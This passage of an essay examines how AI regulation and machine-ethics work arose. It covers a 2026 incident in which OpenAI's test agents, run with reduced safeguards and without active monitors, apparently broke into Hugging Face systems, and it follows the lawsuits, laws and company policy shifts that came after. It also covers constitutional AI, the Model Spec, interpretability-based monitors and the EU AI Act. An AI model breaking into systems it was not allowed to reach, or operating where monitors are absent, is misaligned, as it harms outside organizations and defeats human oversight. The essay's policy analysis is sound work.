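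The FTC was more threatening to the companies because it can use consumer protection law without waiting for Congress. California went further. Its attorney general demanded information from OpenAI, as Mowshowitz noted on the blog thezvi, and the state then sued on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, companies will have to consider the cost of harm from their internal tests as well as from the products they sell.

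### How much the break-in explains

The break-in seems less influential given what came before it. California had passed SB 53, its main law on advanced AI, in September 2025, requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. Legislators passed both laws because they expected serious harm, though no advanced model had yet caused a disaster.

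OpenAI's position had been changing as well. In August 2025, it warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI, 2025). In June 2026, a month before the break-in, it published a blueprint for federal law that already called for mandatory evaluation of the most capable models. Mowshowitz thought the blueprint exceeded expectations (*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi). Also in June, Amodei called for binding audits by independent evaluators, according to The Decoder.

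On 15 July, OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for their AI safety laws. The company says it did not link the Hugging Face break-in to its agents until 20 July, so the break-in probably did not prompt that statement. By late August, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, it cited the recent jump in AI capabilities to explain why it now supported bills it had not endorsed before.

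In the same week as OpenAI's call for federal rules, Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A column in Mint says his warning "unquestionably shook public confidence". The pollster David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

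Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, thinks the break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. Coxon resigned out of conviction, and the resignation harmed nobody. If it was as influential as Wiblin believes, public alarm can grow without a new failure, though people may have taken Coxon's warning more seriously because the break-in was still in the news.

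Companies also had other reasons to speak up. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and midterm elections were approaching. Some critics told the Associated Press that the executives' statements looked like attempts to win over investors. A desire for a good reputation can explain the companies' promises more easily than it can explain OpenAI's decision to delay its largest training run, which had a real downside for the company.

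The policy analyst Philip Fox had predicted something of this kind 16 months before the break-in. In March 2025, he argued in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) that a major "wake-up moment" was likely within one to three years. The public was paying little attention to AI's dangers, so politicians had little to gain from acting on them. Fox expected an accident, a wave of job losses or something entirely unpredictable to change this.

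The forecast was better than Wendell Wallach's later ones because it had a deadline, though almost anything could have counted under its third category. Fox also expected companies to use the quiet period to make themselves harder to regulate, for example by becoming essential to the economy or the military. He proposed that governments fund alignment research before the public started paying attention, because this was relatively cheap and faced little political opposition. On this view, waiting for a failure is a mistake even if the failure will eventually bring support.

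Congress had passed no general law on advanced AI by the time Wiblin discussed the midterm results. The Democrats had won large majorities, but a president who opposed binding rules could still veto a bill. Wiblin thought overcoming a veto would take another shock at least as frightening as the break-in. He urged people to draft good laws before that shock came, which applies Kingdon's theory of the policy window.

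### Did the remedies fit the failure?

Critics argued that the proposed remedies, such as licensing auditors, would not fix the engineering mistakes behind the break-in. OpenAI had run powerful models with reduced safeguards in a test environment that had exploitable flaws. They also argued that the rules would favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and that open-weight developers, who publish their models for others to run, would struggle to put an evaluator everywhere their models are used.

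The complaint about engineering is a fair criticism of the California laws and the accord, but OpenAI fixed many of the engineering problems itself. It also wanted a legal duty to monitor models during development and to warn any organization whose systems a model breaks into. Amodei's evaluators would examine both how companies train their models and the finished products. Such outside scrutiny might have revealed that OpenAI's monitors were not running on its riskiest tests.

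OpenAI answered the charge of favouring large companies by saying that the rules should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, not to start-ups. Lehane argued that public standards would reduce the power of companies that now largely set their own rules. Mowshowitz disputed the claim that the warnings were a marketing exercise. He argued that companies that wanted to frighten people into regulation would not discourage their own employees from speaking about the danger.

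Whether these replies succeed depends on details that the proposals left open. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which had criticized OpenAI's June blueprint, pointed out that the document never defined "severe risk", a term several of its provisions depended on. A broad definition could burden small developers, and a narrow one could let the large companies avoid most of the rules. Former Treasury official Graham Steele told the Associated Press that companies may pressure the evaluators they hire. The dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI gives evaluators and their contacts a reason to worry about such pressure.

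Asking for regulation can be in a company's interest even if it sincerely wants more safety. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, while a law slows them all. Amodei wanted companies to agree on limits on how fast they progress, but competitors who do this may break antitrust law, so he asked for the government's help. The theory that companies wait for governments to impose regulatory pressure does not explain this case, because the companies sought that pressure, at least on terms they had helped to write.

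### Why companies wrote ethical rules for their models

Most of these responses concerned monitoring, auditing and security. Examining why companies began to give their models written ethical principles is a better test of the claim about machine ethics, because these documents describe what a model should consider when it makes a decision. The two best-known are Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec.

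Anthropic published the method behind its constitution in December 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. It called the method constitutional AI, and it has two stages:

1. A model writes an answer, criticizes it in the light of a written principle and revises it. Further training teaches the model to produce answers like the revised ones.
2. The model writes pairs of answers, and an AI system judges which better follows the principles. These judgments become the rewards for more training.

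Earlier methods relied on people to label harmful answers. Anthropic's researchers wanted to use fewer human labels, make the rules easier to inspect and avoid training a model that refused every awkward question. They also expected future models to be too capable for people to supervise unaided. In May 2023 the company published the principles it was using for Claude, which drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

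The researchers did this work mostly to make a useful product and to prepare for more capable models. Conviction also mattered, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. No lawsuit or death involving Claude came before the work, though earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers. The most famous example, Microsoft's Tay, began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

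OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, five months before Garcia sued Character.AI. It said that the document reflected guidance it already used and that it wanted to encourage public discussion of how models should behave. User complaints had some influence on the publication, though they were about annoyance rather than injury. In February 2023, after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased or offensive, OpenAI explained how it shaped the model's behavior and promised to share more of its rules.

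Companies that make general chatbots can hardly avoid thinking about ethics. People ask ChatGPT about abortion, revenge and their dying parents, and its designers cannot write a separate rule for each conversation. In December 2024 OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. A model trained this way comes close to Moor's idea of an explicit ethical agent. OpenAI wanted the method to make its models safer and more useful, by making them harder to trick and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

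Harm seems to have had more influence on later versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI expanded the document's mental health guidance in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, and told models to support users' relationships with other people. In December it added principles for users under 18. The lawsuits, the new California law and OpenAI's own research were all responses to a problem that had become public, and any of them could have prompted these changes.

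Anthropic rewrote Claude's constitution in January 2026, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as main author. The new version explains the reasons for its principles in detail and generally relies on good judgment rather than strict rules, though it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to create biological weapons. One argument for relying on judgment is that a model can learn the wrong lesson from a narrow rule. If it must always tell upset people to seek professional help, even when this does not help them, it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping them.

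This argument comes from a theory of how models learn, and Anthropic did not present the rewrite as a response to a scandal. The case also shows that liability and machine ethics can conflict. Telling every upset user to see a professional might be the safest policy in court, but Anthropic thought it could make the model's character worse.

Product needs and conviction therefore explain the origin of these documents better than harm does, though harm helps explain some revisions. Companies may describe their own motives flatteringly, and they could have been anticipating laws without saying so. Still, the dates are evidence against the claim that companies ignore machine ethics until somebody gets hurt. They are also consistent with Allen, Wallach and Smit's prediction that moral decision-making would let companies deploy machines in more places.

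### Distant goals and nearer ones

AI safety research can also shift toward nearer-term problems without an accident. Anthropic has a large interpretability team, and in April 2025 Amodei set a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He feared that models would become very powerful before anyone understood them. On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey, a researcher on the team, announced that the team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months.

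Lindsey said the main reason was that a complete explanation had proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text were making progress. Anthropic was already building monitors with these methods, though the team did not think they were reliable enough to be the main defence. This resembles the Andersons' choice to work on immediate, practical problems.

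The change supports the idea that people prefer problems with near-term benefits, but it does not show that they found the distant ones boring. Anthropic had spent years on the earlier, harder goal. The break-in may have made monitoring more urgent, but the difficulty of that goal would have been reason enough to change course.

Amodei applied similar reasoning to earlier proposals to slow AI. He wrote that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, some early neglect was a reasonable decision to wait for models worth studying. But constitutional AI began with those weaker models and Anthropic still uses a version of it, so at least some early work lasted.

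### The EU AI Act and its delays

The European Union's AI Act is a test of whether regulation changes research when no particular failure comes first. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it became law in August 2024. Its rules for makers of general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. Stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, were due in August 2026.

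The EU AI Act prompted some research. In October 2024, researchers from ETH Zurich and two other organizations released COMPL-AI, a set of tests that turns the act's general requirements into measurements of language models. They had to decide, for instance, what it means in practice for a model to be robust or fair. The project probably would not have happened without the law, but many of the tests already existed, so part of the work was matching them to the act's requirements.

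The EU AI Act's effect on the leading companies is harder to identify. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the act's duties for general-purpose models, while Meta refused. Signatories that make the most advanced models agree to assess risks such as loss of control, but they were already testing for many of these risks. The act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

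In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, observed in September that Brussels had just agreed to scale back rules similar to the ones OpenAI was requesting. The law had required technical work faster than standards bodies could do it. This counts against the idea that pressure is enough, since even a credible deadline cannot make people agree quickly on how to measure fairness.

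The delay could still help test whether deadlines drive research. If they do, work on high-risk systems should have slowed after the postponement, while work on general-purpose models, whose developers' duties had already begun, should have continued. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet, and Silva's count of conference papers ends in 2025. Researchers also choose topics a year or more before they publish, so an effect might not appear until 2027.

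Even if the act has a large effect, it might do little for machine ethics. It requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A hiring company can meet the oversight requirement by leaving difficult decisions to a trained employee. This may be good for applicants, and it is close to what van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommended, but it reduces the need for a machine that can make ethical decisions itself.
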